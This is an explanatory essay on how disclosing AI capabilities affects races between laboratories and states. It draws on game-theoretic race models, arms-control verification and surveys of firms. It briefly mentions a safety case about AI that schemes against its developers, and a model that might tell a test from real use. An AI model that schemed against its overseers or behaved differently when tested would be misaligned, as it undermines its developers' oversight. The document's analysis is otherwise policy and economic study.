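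Fearon's account starts with states that already have secrets. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), ask where the secrets come from. In their model, states choose in private how heavily to arm and then bargain. If a rival were certain that a state had armed heavily, and would therefore offer it a good settlement, the state could secretly skip the expense and get the same settlement. The rival would anticipate this, so it could not stay certain. States therefore keep each other uncertain about their arms, and sometimes they misjudge each other badly enough to go to war. If AI competition works similarly, then competitors partly keep each other uncertain on purpose, and more openness would require them to give up an advantage.

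Proof can also leave the party that offers it worse off on average. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a game in which an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack, without knowing whether the defender is strong or weak. An AI adviser with this information, acting to help the defender, can reveal it publicly in a form the attacker can check. When the defender is strong, the adviser reveals it and the attacker stays away, but the defender's average payoff is still lower than it would be without the adviser.

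The reason is unravelling. Suppose an uncertain attacker would have chosen a minor attack, in which the defender loses 2. With the adviser present, a strong defender loses nothing, but the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, in which a weak defender loses 6. If strength and weakness are equally likely, the defender's average loss rises from 2 to 3, even though the attacker's estimate is now perfect. The defender would do better if the adviser could promise in advance to reveal nothing, whatever it found.

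Revealing a military capability can impress an adversary, but many capabilities lose value once revealed because the adversary can develop countermeasures. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long used clandestine American capabilities from the Cold War to study when states reveal such capabilities. They argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability when it has others that could do the same job and when the adversary would struggle to respond. By that reasoning, a government would readily reveal an AI system that plans military supplies well, but would hide one that had found a flaw in an adversary's network, because the adversary could repair the flaw within days. Rivals may therefore be least likely to see the capabilities they most need to know about.

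Governments have long deceived rivals by both exaggerating and hiding their capabilities. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force in the late 1950s. Iraq's government struggled to convince others that it had destroyed its banned weapons, even though it had.

### Warnings that look like manoeuvres

An AI company may also want to warn a competitor that the technology is becoming dangerous, but the competitor has to consider whether the warning is sincere or an attempt to slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this suspicion using a model of two AI laboratories. Each has a private early warning system that gives it evidence about an approaching risk, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

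Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much suspicion weakens a warning. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next generation of systems is dangerous. A warning system raises the alarm in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the competitor trusts another laboratory's report of an alarm, it raises its estimate to 47 per cent. If it thinks there is an even chance that the laboratory would have reported an alarm whether or not the system had raised one, it raises its estimate to only 15 per cent.

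One of the model's two results is that selective disclosure can undermine trust in everything the laboratories share. A laboratory may select its evidence to make a warning seem more severe, perhaps with a good motive, such as persuading a reckless competitor to take precautions. But a competitor who expects selection discounts the evidence. A warning is as credible as possible only when the competitor is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

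The model's other result is called a hysteresis trap. In physics, hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so it may not change when one would expect it to. In the model, laboratories wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. Suppose two laboratories would pause together at a 30 per cent risk, but neither would pause alone below 70 per cent. A warning that puts the risk at 47 per cent then leads neither to pause, even if the evidence is compelling and both believe it. The trap would therefore remain even if the laboratories solved the problem of trust.

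The two results are in tension. A laboratory far behind cannot easily check a warning that depends on a system it does not yet have, while a close competitor can check the warning but has the most to lose by pausing. The model also includes a simplified method for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI that schemes against its developers.

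Rivals would find a real accident harder to dismiss as a manoeuvre. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different race model to argue that even a limited disaster would probably not slow a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Competitors would raise their estimate of the danger but still feel pressure to deploy first, and in some conditions they would speed up. The accident would have a decisive effect only if it changed the rewards, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

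Competitors who want to stop together must also learn whether the others have stopped. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia. Two firms develop a technology whose advance raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both their profits. Each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. A firm that stops first is betting that its rival is rational and will also stop when it finds out. In this model, trust is the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational.

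When trust is low, the firms always race until the disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, the outcome also depends on how quickly each firm learns what the other has done, but faster learning doesn't always help. If firms learn somewhat faster, they lose little by waiting to see what their rival does, so a firm that would have stopped early now waits. If they learn very quickly, firms stop early again, because each can count on a quick response. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help.

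### Proof and what it gives away

A developer's claim is credible when making it would hurt the developer more if it were false. Grossman's paper describes how a seller can make such a claim when nobody can check quality directly. A car buyer cannot judge how well a factory built a car, but can tell when it breaks down. A full warranty against breakdowns costs the seller of a bad car much more than the seller of a good one, so it substitutes for proof of quality.

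An AI laboratory can similarly make its capabilities believable through a demonstration that a weak laboratory could not imitate. Publishing the solution to a famous unsolved problem does this, as long as outsiders can check the solution and can tell that people did not produce it. The solution sets only a lower limit on what the laboratory can do, and it may also show rivals which line of research is working.

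Third-party testing helps only if the rival trusts the tester more than the developer and the tester examined the developer's best model rather than one picked for the test. A tester that the developer pays, or that answers to the developer's government, may convince that country's public but not its adversary. To judge a model properly, the tester may also need to see how it works inside or run it without its safeguards, and would then hold information that a spy would want.

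Inspection is the only one of these methods that could show that a rival has nothing more to hide, but it is also the most intrusive. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this intrusiveness is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons. A state must be transparent enough for an adversary to detect cheating, but the same transparency can reveal where its forces are weak or how to attack them. When no arrangement offers enough reassurance without too much exposure, states don't reach an agreement. Coe and Vaynman trace the problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War, cases that by their calculation account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

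Better equipment can sometimes limit what an inspection reveals. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. Experts developed equipment that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted, so inspectors could identify the banned missile without examining it in detail and with little disruption to Soviet operations.

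Inspectors would need a measurement of AI capabilities that independent experts accept as objective, and Fujimoto and Benz find none. Methods for inferring a neural network's abilities from its internal workings are not yet mature enough to provide one. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate, so a measurement agreed for one generation of systems may not suit the next.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that nuclear programmes need visible, specialised facilities, while a military AI system may be functionally the same as a civilian one. Monitoring AI would therefore expose a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones. They propose that a group of leading states and companies require military systems to carry identifying marks, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, instead of limiting AI in general.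 Outsiders could then tell what a system is for without examining it closely. This would make a rival's purposes clearer but reveal little about how capable its systems are.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about monitoring. They argue that it need not be perfect and that states could combine third-party auditors, whistleblowers and checks built into AI chips. Three independent checks that each had an even chance of catching a secret project would together catch it about 88 per cent of the time. The chance would be lower if the same hiding place could defeat all three.

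*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants supported sharing general findings widely but sharing detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies. This arrangement works between adversaries only if both sides trust the same body, and few such bodies exist.

### Embedded evaluators and the US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, among other steps to slow the race. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that month that Anthropic had committed to this step and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match it. At the start of October these commitments were less than four weeks old. Because embedded evaluators could see unreleased models, they could in principle confirm that a company was not holding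 back something much stronger, which a public demonstration cannot do.

The findings would correct a rival's estimate only if they reached the rival and the rival believed them. OpenAI and Anthropic might come to trust each other's evaluators, particularly if the same organisation worked in both. Chinese officials would have less reason to believe evaluators whom American companies had invited in. The pledges also cover only the companies that made them, so they give Americans no better view of Chinese laboratories.

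Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States announced on 25 September, after a summit between the two presidents, separate government talks with China and a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence", although China's own statement called the talks the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

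This resembles what Fujimoto and Benz call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. An incident channel would carry news of accidents, which can reveal that a system was more capable than outsiders thought. It would not provide test results or access to laboratories unless the two governments added them. As in the early-warning model, each government could also suspect the other of exaggerating a danger to slow its rival down. The channel would be more useful if its warnings came with evidence that the recipient could check, such as a test that each side could run on its own systems.

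## What accurate estimates do to safety in models of a race

Race models predict how much care a developer will take if disclosure shows it exactly how capable its rival is. They assume that each competitor acts in its own interest.

Armstrong and colleagues built a simple model of teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. In the version with two developers, each has a capability *x*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a developer down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the developer with the higher performance wins. The winner then uses its system, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both developers equally.

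Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* is the developer's enmity toward the rival. If *η* is 0, the developer does not care who wins, and if *η* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Taking full precautions lowers a developer's performance by one unit, so the model measures capability gaps in terms of precautions, not months. A developer that leads by 0.45 could take 45 per cent of full precautions and still draw level with a rival that took none. The model draws each developer's capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum *μ* equally likely. If *μ* is large, developers usually differ by more than anyone can gain from skipping precautions, but if it is small, skipping them can easily decide the race.

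### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither developer could gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three cases, in which each developer knows both developers' capabilities, only its own, or neither. The examples below use an enmity of 0.9, so each developer would much rather win but still slightly prefers its rival's success to a disaster.

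When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.45 and *η* = 0.9, the leader chooses 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to choose a safety level below 0.05, which would be worth less than 0.05 to it because a disaster would be almost certain. Letting the leader win is worth 0.1 × 0.5, which is also 0.05, so the laggard has no reason to go lower. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard would choose a safety level just under 0.15 and win, because letting the leader win would be worth only 0.06 to it.

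When each developer knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*), again up to a maximum of 1. Here that is *x*/1.9, so a developer with a capability of 1 chooses 0.53 and one with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.26. Strong developers expect to win and give up some of their advantage for more safety, while weak ones accept more risk for a chance of winning.

Finally, the developers may not know even their own capabilities, in which case they all choose the same safety, *μ*/(2*η*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues think this case resembles AI research in 2013, when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it.

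### How the risks compare

The risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* for the winner. Armstrong and colleagues plot this risk on graphs, and the percentages in the table are calculated from their formulas.

| Maximum capability *μ* | Unknown to all | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

In the top row, where *μ* is 1, the stronger of two developers has an average capability of two thirds. Dividing this by 1.9 gives a safety of 0.35, so the private risk is 65 per cent. The average gap between the two developers is one third, and dividing this by 0.9 gives a safety of 0.37, so the public risk is 63 per cent. When *μ* is at least 1.9, the private risk is (1 + *η*)²/(3*μ*²) and the public risk is *η*/*μ* − *η*²/(3*μ*²).

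As *μ* grows, public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge because winners take risks for different reasons in the two cases. If capabilities are private, only a weak winner takes risks, and a weak developer wins only if its rival is weak too. If they are public, the winner takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. When *μ* is 4, both developers have capabilities below 1.9 about 23 per cent of the time, but they are within 0.9 of each other about 40 per cent of the time.

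Emery-Xu and colleagues, who generalise this model, state that if the better performer always wins, public knowledge is riskier when *μ* exceeds ((1 + *η*)³ + *η*²)/(3*η*), which is 2.84 at an enmity of 0.9. But in the table, public knowledge is already riskier at a *μ* of 2. Setting the two risks equal gives (1 + *η*)² where the paper has (1 + *η*)³, so the cube is probably a misprint. The corrected condition is exact only for enmities up to about 0.62. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risks are equal at a *μ* of 1.67. At 0.9, the formula for smaller values of *μ* applies, and the risks are equal at about 1.44.

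The safest column is the one in which no developer knows any capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this is never riskier than each developer knowing only its own capability, however likely a lead is to win the race. When *μ* is 1, for example, developers without this knowledge all choose a safety of 0.56. Once each learns its own capability, a middling developer drops to 0.26, although its chance of winning is one half either way, and even the strongest possible developer chooses only 0.53.

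This happens because developers' performances are closer together when they know their own capabilities. Developers who don't know their capabilities all give up the same amount of performance for safety, so their performances spread as widely as their capabilities. When developers do know, the weaker ones take less care than the stronger ones, which narrows the range of their performances by about half. A small cut in safety then moves a developer past about twice as many possible rivals.

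A government cannot apply this result by making itself ignorant. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower bound on what states know, because a real state has some idea of how to build the technology.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. They keep the capabilities, safety levels and enmity, but make the winner partly a matter of luck. If the performances are *k₁* and *k₂*, the first competitor wins with probability

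exp(*mk₁*) / (exp(*mk₁*) + exp(*mk₂*))

Here exp is the exponential function and *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 88 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Training a larger model by a known method looks more like the second case. But they admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

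In the simplest case, two rivals know they are exactly level, and each chooses a safety of 2/(*mη*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity *η* of 0.9, they take every precaution when *m* is 2, but choose a safety of 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.11 when it is 20. Their safety approaches 0 as *m* grows without limit. In this model, the danger of knowing that a rival is close therefore depends on how much a small advantage is worth.

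Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness when capabilities are unknown or private, except where risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher in the limit of high decisiveness than when decisiveness is near zero. In their simulations, risk climbs steeply at first, then falls slightly once decisiveness (*m*) passes about 20.

Their main result is that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. In their example, with *μ* at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two when *m* passes 6. Below that, it is safer because competitors who are far apart learn this and compete less, and because luck gives those who are close less reason to cut corners. With private information, a weak competitor does not know that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks. At a *μ* of 1.44,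 the calculation in the table above shows the two risks becoming equal again as *m* grows without limit, so in this example public knowledge is riskier only when decisiveness is high but not extreme.

The paper uses several historical races as illustrations, including the one to build intercontinental missiles. It advises governments to disclose when decisiveness is low and to be wary of disclosing when it is high. It also warns against hype, since competitors who believe that progress will be rapid and certain will think cutting corners is worthwhile. Disclosure can encourage that belief, because rivals who see a striking demonstration learn how far ahead its maker is and may also become convinced that the route is clear, which raises the decisiveness they act on. The model cannot show this effect because it assumes that everyone knows *m* from the start.

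The basic model also allows only the winner's system to cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter as well, safety fell in all three conditions. Each competitor then gets less of the benefit of its own care, and the loser, which tends to be less careful than the winner, adds to the danger.

### Putting a mistake into the models

No competitor has a mistaken estimate in any of the three conditions. A competitor that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the range it was drawn from and how likely each value is, and all competitors share this correct prior. The published results therefore compare knowing a rival's capability with being uncertain about it. The simple argument for disclosure is that it replaces mistaken estimates with knowledge, so testing that argument requires adding mistaken estimates to the models.

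Suppose the race is fully decisive, enmity is 0.9, and capabilities seem to be public, but both developers have the same wrong figure for the gap between them. If they believe the gap is 0.09 when it is really 0.45, the leader overestimates its rival and chooses a safety of 0.1. Learning the truth raises its safety to 0.5. If they believe the gap is 0.45 when it is really 0.09, the leader underestimates its rival, and learning the truth lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.1. Each correction removes an error of 0.36 and changes the leader's safety by 0.4, but in opposite directions.

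The risk of disaster does not follow the leader's safety exactly, because a mistake can change who wins.

| Belief before disclosure | True gap | Winner before disclosure | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe 0.09 | 0.45 | Leader | 90% | 50% |
| Both believe 0.45 | 0.09 | Laggard | 95% | 90% |
| Leader believes 0.45, laggard knows the truth and the leader's mistake | 0.09 | Laggard | 59% | 90% |

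In the second row the laggard chooses a safety of 0.05, which would be its best choice if the gap were 0.45. The gap is smaller than either side thinks, so the laggard wins and its careless system goes into use. Correcting the estimates makes the leader much less careful but puts it back in front, so the overall risk falls a little. If enmity is only 0.5, however, the laggard is less desperate and chooses a safety of 0.45, and the same correction raises the risk from 55 to 82 per cent.

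The third row describes a complacent leader whose rival is better informed. The laggard can overtake a leader that has chosen a safety of 0.5 by choosing one just below 0.41, so it has no need to take greater risks. When the leader discovers how close the race is, its safety drops to 0.1 and the risk rises by about half.

Developers can also share a mistake when capabilities are private. Suppose *μ* is 1, so that rivals' capabilities average 0.5, but both developers think the average is 0.67 because they believe high capabilities are more common than low ones. Suppose also that they put the chance of a rival being weaker than *x* at *x*², which has the same effect as believing they face two rivals instead of one. Each then chooses a safety of *x*/2.8 instead of *x*/1.9, and the risk is 76 per cent, against 65 per cent with a correct prior. If they instead think the average is 0.33 and put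 that chance at the square root of *x*, each chooses *x*/1.45 and the risk is 54 per cent.

If a disclosure reveals everyone's exact capability, the risk becomes 63 per cent whatever developers believed before. It falls from 76 per cent if they had overestimated their rivals and rises from 54 per cent if they had underestimated them, even though their estimates become equally accurate in both cases.

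These effects are smaller when the race is less decisive. With *m* at 6, a numerical solution of the model puts the leader's safety at 0.40 for a known gap of 0.09 and 0.60 for a known gap of 0.45, so correcting the leader's estimate changes its safety half as much as in a fully decisive race. When *m* is low enough, even rivals who know they are level take every precaution, so telling them they are level does no harm.

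These models best support the simple argument when the mistake is an overestimate. In the examples above, correcting an overestimate always lowered the risk. Correcting an underestimate raised it in every case but one, where the risk fell by five percentage points.

### Whether the close race is the dangerous one

In both models, a wide, known gap is safe for the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, finds that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. The results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues let each competitor choose once, while Stafford and colleagues let states wait and learn.

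Each state in their model has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up one level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, if it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version is riskier until a state reaches level 3, when it can deploy without danger. The first state to deploy successfully wins. Losing carries a penalty of *e*, which again measures enmity and is always smaller than the penalty for a disaster.

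A state at level 1 has no safer version to fall back on. If its rival is at level 2, it can either gamble with a technology it barely understands or wait and probably lose. Stafford and colleagues call such a state a frustrated laggard. The leader may also hurry, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can achieve what it could before at much lower risk, and it becomes more careful.

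A laggard that bitterly fears losing may still wait rather than gamble if its technology has almost no chance of working, and one with decent technology may wait if it can live with the rival's success. Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by what they call low-tech performance, roughly how likely the laggard's existing technology is to produce a result. If the product is above a threshold, the gap is riskier than the tie. If it is somewhat lower, the laggard holds back until it catches up, and the tie is riskier. If it is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. The conditions include slow or fast progress, and a moderate risk from deploying the most powerful version.

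An enmity of 0.8 with a performance of 0.1 gives the same product as an enmity of 0.4 with a performance of 0.2, so a weak but desperate laggard can be as dangerous as a stronger one that minds losing less. Stafford and colleagues compare laggards to runners. Runners level with the leader have little reason to cheat, and those far behind give up. Those some way back, who can still win but only by cutting a corner, are the most likely to cheat.

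The states in this model see each other's knowledge levels exactly, so it contains no mistaken estimates either. But it gives a reason to consider what the laggard, as well as the leader, learns from a disclosure. A laggard that had underestimated the leader might learn that it is one step behind and begin to gamble, or learn that it is hopelessly behind and stop. An observer who knew only that the laggard's estimate had become more accurate could not predict which would happen.

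The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues contains a weaker version of the frustrated laggard. With *m* at 6 and enmity at 0.9, a laggard that knows it is 0.45 behind chooses a safety of 0.30, compared with 0.37 in a tie. But the leader chooses 0.60 and wins about 71 per cent of the time, so the race is still safer overall than a tie. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the leader's caution may not make up for the laggard's risk-taking.

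Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which cyber-espionage leaves great powers few secrets. If two hostile states end up with the same knowledge, they may take fewer risks. But stolen knowledge can also make a laggard strong enough to gamble when it was previously too weak, and a state with a temporary lead has a reason to use it before losing it. These effects come from disclosing methods rather than capabilities.

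### Lowering the stakes before revealing the gap

In these models, more enmity never makes a race safer and usually makes it more dangerous, though the models differ on how capability gaps affect safety. Reducing enmity also makes disclosure less harmful. When enmity is 0.5 instead of 0.9, a leader that learns its lead is only 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.18 instead of 0.1, and one with a lead of 0.45 chooses 0.9 instead of 0.5.

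Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study one way to do this. A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of extremely large profits to good causes. Because the winner keeps less, losing matters less, and developers behave as if their enmity were lower. Bova and colleagues multiply enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *τ* is the share pledged and *d* measures how little the developers value the donations, from 0 (as much as their own profits) to 1 (no more than a disaster).

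If developers pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.4, the factor is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. An enmity of 0.9 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.56, and a leader with a known lead of 0.45 raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. With a lead of 0.09, its safety rises only from 0.1 to 0.16, so a pledge of this size adds little safety when the race is nearly level. If developers pledged the whole prize, the factor would be zero and they would take every precaution regardless of the gap.

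Disclosure could make developers regret the pledge if they signed it before anyone knew who was ahead. Bova and colleagues calculate that developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning everyone's capabilities, and that joining is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no developer is bound alone. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a developer that won the race might become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

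### Publishing what language models can do

In all of these models, a competitor knows how dangerous its own choices are. A developer that chooses a safety of 0.5 knows it is accepting an even chance of disaster. Real developers often do not know what their systems can do, and this is the basis of a different case for openness about language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text).

A developer that underestimates its own model may guard it too lightly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments are also more likely to act when they have clear evidence of dangerous abilities. Published test results add little to what the laboratories pushing hardest already know from working with the models every day, but outsiders learn much more from them. If this is right, publishing the results increases caution without speeding up the race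 by much.

The race models do not contradict this, because here people learn how dangerous the technology is, not how far apart the rivals are. An example from Stafford and colleagues even supports it. With an enmity of 0.3 and a known gap, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if the chance of a disaster each time is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while the gap lasts. States that learned the chance was 21 per cent rather than 16 could therefore become much more cautious.

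Conversely, if states discovered that the danger was 16 per cent rather than 21, they would deploy more, and the overall risk could rise even though each deployment was safer than they had thought. As with estimates of rivals, only one of the two possible corrections makes states more careful. That correction also has less effect as enmity rises, because states that badly want to win need a greater danger to hold them back.

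A developer usually learns from a test result both what models of this type can do, such as break into computer networks, and which rival has such a model. Revealing which rival has it could start a contest for the best published score. To avoid this, testers could publish how many of the models they tried could do each task, without naming the models. Everyone would then learn what the technology can do, but not where each rival stands.

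In the terms of the race models, this keeps capabilities private while making the danger public. Whether that improves safety depends on how decisive a small lead is. If a small lead would win the race, withholding the ranking can prevent the leader from cutting corners against a close rival. In a less decisive race, withholding it would do harm, because weak competitors would not learn how far behind they were and would keep taking risks. The ranking may not stay hidden for long, since developers can run many of the tests themselves on any rival model that is on sale.

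Another objection is that publication attracts investment and speeds up progress. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues can assess this, since competitors in their models have a fixed capability and cannot choose how much to spend. The reply is that early investment uses up the easy improvements, so some of the lost time comes back later, when systems are more dangerous and people can use the time better. If publication brings progress forward by a day, half a day comes back later, and later time is worth twice as much, the loss and the gain cancel out. If only a tenth of a day comes back, four fifths of the loss remains. Nobody has measured how much time comes back or how much more it is worth, so the reply shows only that the net loss could be small.

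The harm from testing also depends on what the testers publish and on what would have happened without them. A tester who tries something hobbyists would have tried within weeks gives away little. Testers give away more if they publish the software they built to find a model's limits, such as a program that lets the model work through a long task in steps. Some supporters of openness would accept this because people can more easily follow a system that works in readable steps than one that does everything internally. Critics reply that developers will train such systems on whole tasks until the steps no longer reveal much about how the system reached its result.

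## Experiments that told people or firms about their rivals

In most of the race-model examples, a competitor takes less care when it learns it has underestimated a rival and more care when it learns it has overestimated one. Researchers can test whether real people and firms react this way by giving accurate information about rivals to a randomly chosen half of the participants and none to the rest. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck can be attributed to the information.

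Economists have run two large experiments of this kind on companies. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran the earlier one, reported in *The Innovation Race*, as part of the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions in early 2025. Each estimated the share of companies of its own size and sector that already used robots or AI. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. Every firm then predicted the share for 2027 and reported which of the technologies it planned to be using by then.

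Firms in the control group, which received no figure, badly underestimated their rivals' use of AI. They guessed about 13 per cent on average, 24.6 percentage points too low. Ninety-three per cent guessed at least 2.5 points too low, and 5 per cent at least 2.5 points too high. Cullen and colleagues suggest that impressions go out of date because AI use is growing fast. The share of Italian firms using AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Some firms also hide what they have adopted to protect an advantage, so rivals learn about it through personal contacts. Both explanations could apply to AI developers' estimates of each other, and would make those estimates too low.

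### A correction that stopped short

Cullen and colleagues estimate that firms that received the figure gave it a weight of only 0.26 when revising their own estimates. A firm that had guessed 15 per cent and then learned that the share was 40 per cent would raise its estimate by 6.5 percentage points. Firms also expected adoption to grow, so each point added to their estimate of the present share raised their forecast for 2027 by about 1.5 points.

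Firms that had received the figure forecast, on average, that 27.4 per cent of their rivals would be using the technologies in 2027, compared with 19.3 per cent in the control group. But the figure averaged about 38 per cent and described adoption up to the end of 2024, so the typical firm still expected fewer of its rivals to be using the technologies in 2027 than were already using them or about to start.

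The weight of 0.26 that firms gave the average figure looks too low. The average came from the answers of 154 firms, which implies a sampling error of about four points. The firms' own guesses were off by about 25. Someone who knew both error sizes would give the average a weight above 0.95 under the formula for combining a prior with a signal. Firms may have been too sure of their guesses, or doubted that a survey of their sector described the rivals they had in mind.

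The estimated response may also be too low. Most firms could change their first guess after seeing the figure, and some did, so Cullen and colleagues replaced the guesses with predictions based on each firm's characteristics. These predictions are imprecise, which tends to shrink the estimate.

### What the firms planned to do

The information raised the share of firms planning to use robots by 2027 from 37.6 to 44.3 per cent, a difference that would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. It had no clear effect on plans for predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, or generative AI, which produces text and images. Comparing firms with similar initial errors, Cullen and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of adoption a firm expected among its rivals made it 0.704 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots.

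A response that strong would amplify a small change. Suppose some event raises planned robot use by one point across an industry, and every firm learns of it. Firms would respond by adding 0.704 points, then another 0.496, and so on, for a total increase of about 3.4 points. This assumes that all firms see each other's plans clearly and respond equally, but the Italian firms still had an inaccurate view of their rivals after being told about them.

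The experiment also shows why it is risky to infer the effect of beliefs from correlations. In the control group, firms that expected more of their rivals to adopt were more likely to plan to use robots and both kinds of AI. But when the researchers changed firms' expectations, only the plans for robots clearly changed. Firms that are keen on AI may assume that their rivals are too. Similarly, a government that races and expects its rival to race is not necessarily racing because of that expectation.

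Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, ran a similar experiment with the European Central Bank (ECB) in twelve euro-area countries in late 2025. Firms estimated the share of similar companies that had invested in AI by June of that year, first in their own country and also in Germany, France and Italy, the three largest economies. A random half then received the survey figures for their own country and for the three largest economies. Most interviews took place by telephone, and the two groups' first guesses were almost identical, so there is no sign that firms changed those guesses after receiving the figures.

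| | Italian experiment | Twelve-country experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Firms analysed | about 3,080 | 3,316 |
| Average underestimate of rivals | 24.6 points | 14 points (own country), 7 points (three largest economies) |
| Weight given to the information | 0.26 | 0.35 (own country), 0.36 (three largest economies) |
| Rise in expected adoption by rivals | 8.1 points | 4.3 points (own country), 3.3 points (three largest economies) |
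| Effect on the firm's own plans | 6.7 points more firms planned to use robots; no clear effect for AI | AI's share of planned investment rose from 8.33 to 10.13 per cent |

The two experiments' results on AI seem to conflict, but they measured different outcomes. Cullen and colleagues measured whether a firm planned to use AI at all, and about half of the control group already did. Baumann and colleagues measured the share of its investment a firm planned to spend on AI, and they also found no clear effect on whether firms planned to spend anything. The figure shown to the Italian firms also combined robots with AI, so firms could not tell how many of their rivals were using AI. The Italian estimates are still compatible with a modest effect, a rise of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI.

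### Firms that had overestimated their rivals

The simple argument for disclosure requires firms that had overestimated their rivals to lower their estimates as readily as the others raised theirs. The Italian experiment cannot show whether they do, because only 5 per cent of the control group, about 76 firms, had made that mistake, and Cullen and colleagues give no separate estimate for them. The size of the error did matter. Among the half of firms that had underestimated rivals the most, the information raised expected adoption by 13.3 points and plans to use robots by 11.2. In the other half, which included the firms that had overestimated, the rises were 3.2 and 3.4 points, and neither was statistically significant.

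Baumann and colleagues found that, for each point of initial error about rivals at home, the information moved a firm's expectations by about 0.3 of a point towards the published figure. A firm whose guess was off by 20 points in either direction would therefore move about six points closer. Firms that had overestimated their domestic rivals cut their planned AI spending, firms that had underestimated them raised it, and firms that had been about right changed it little.

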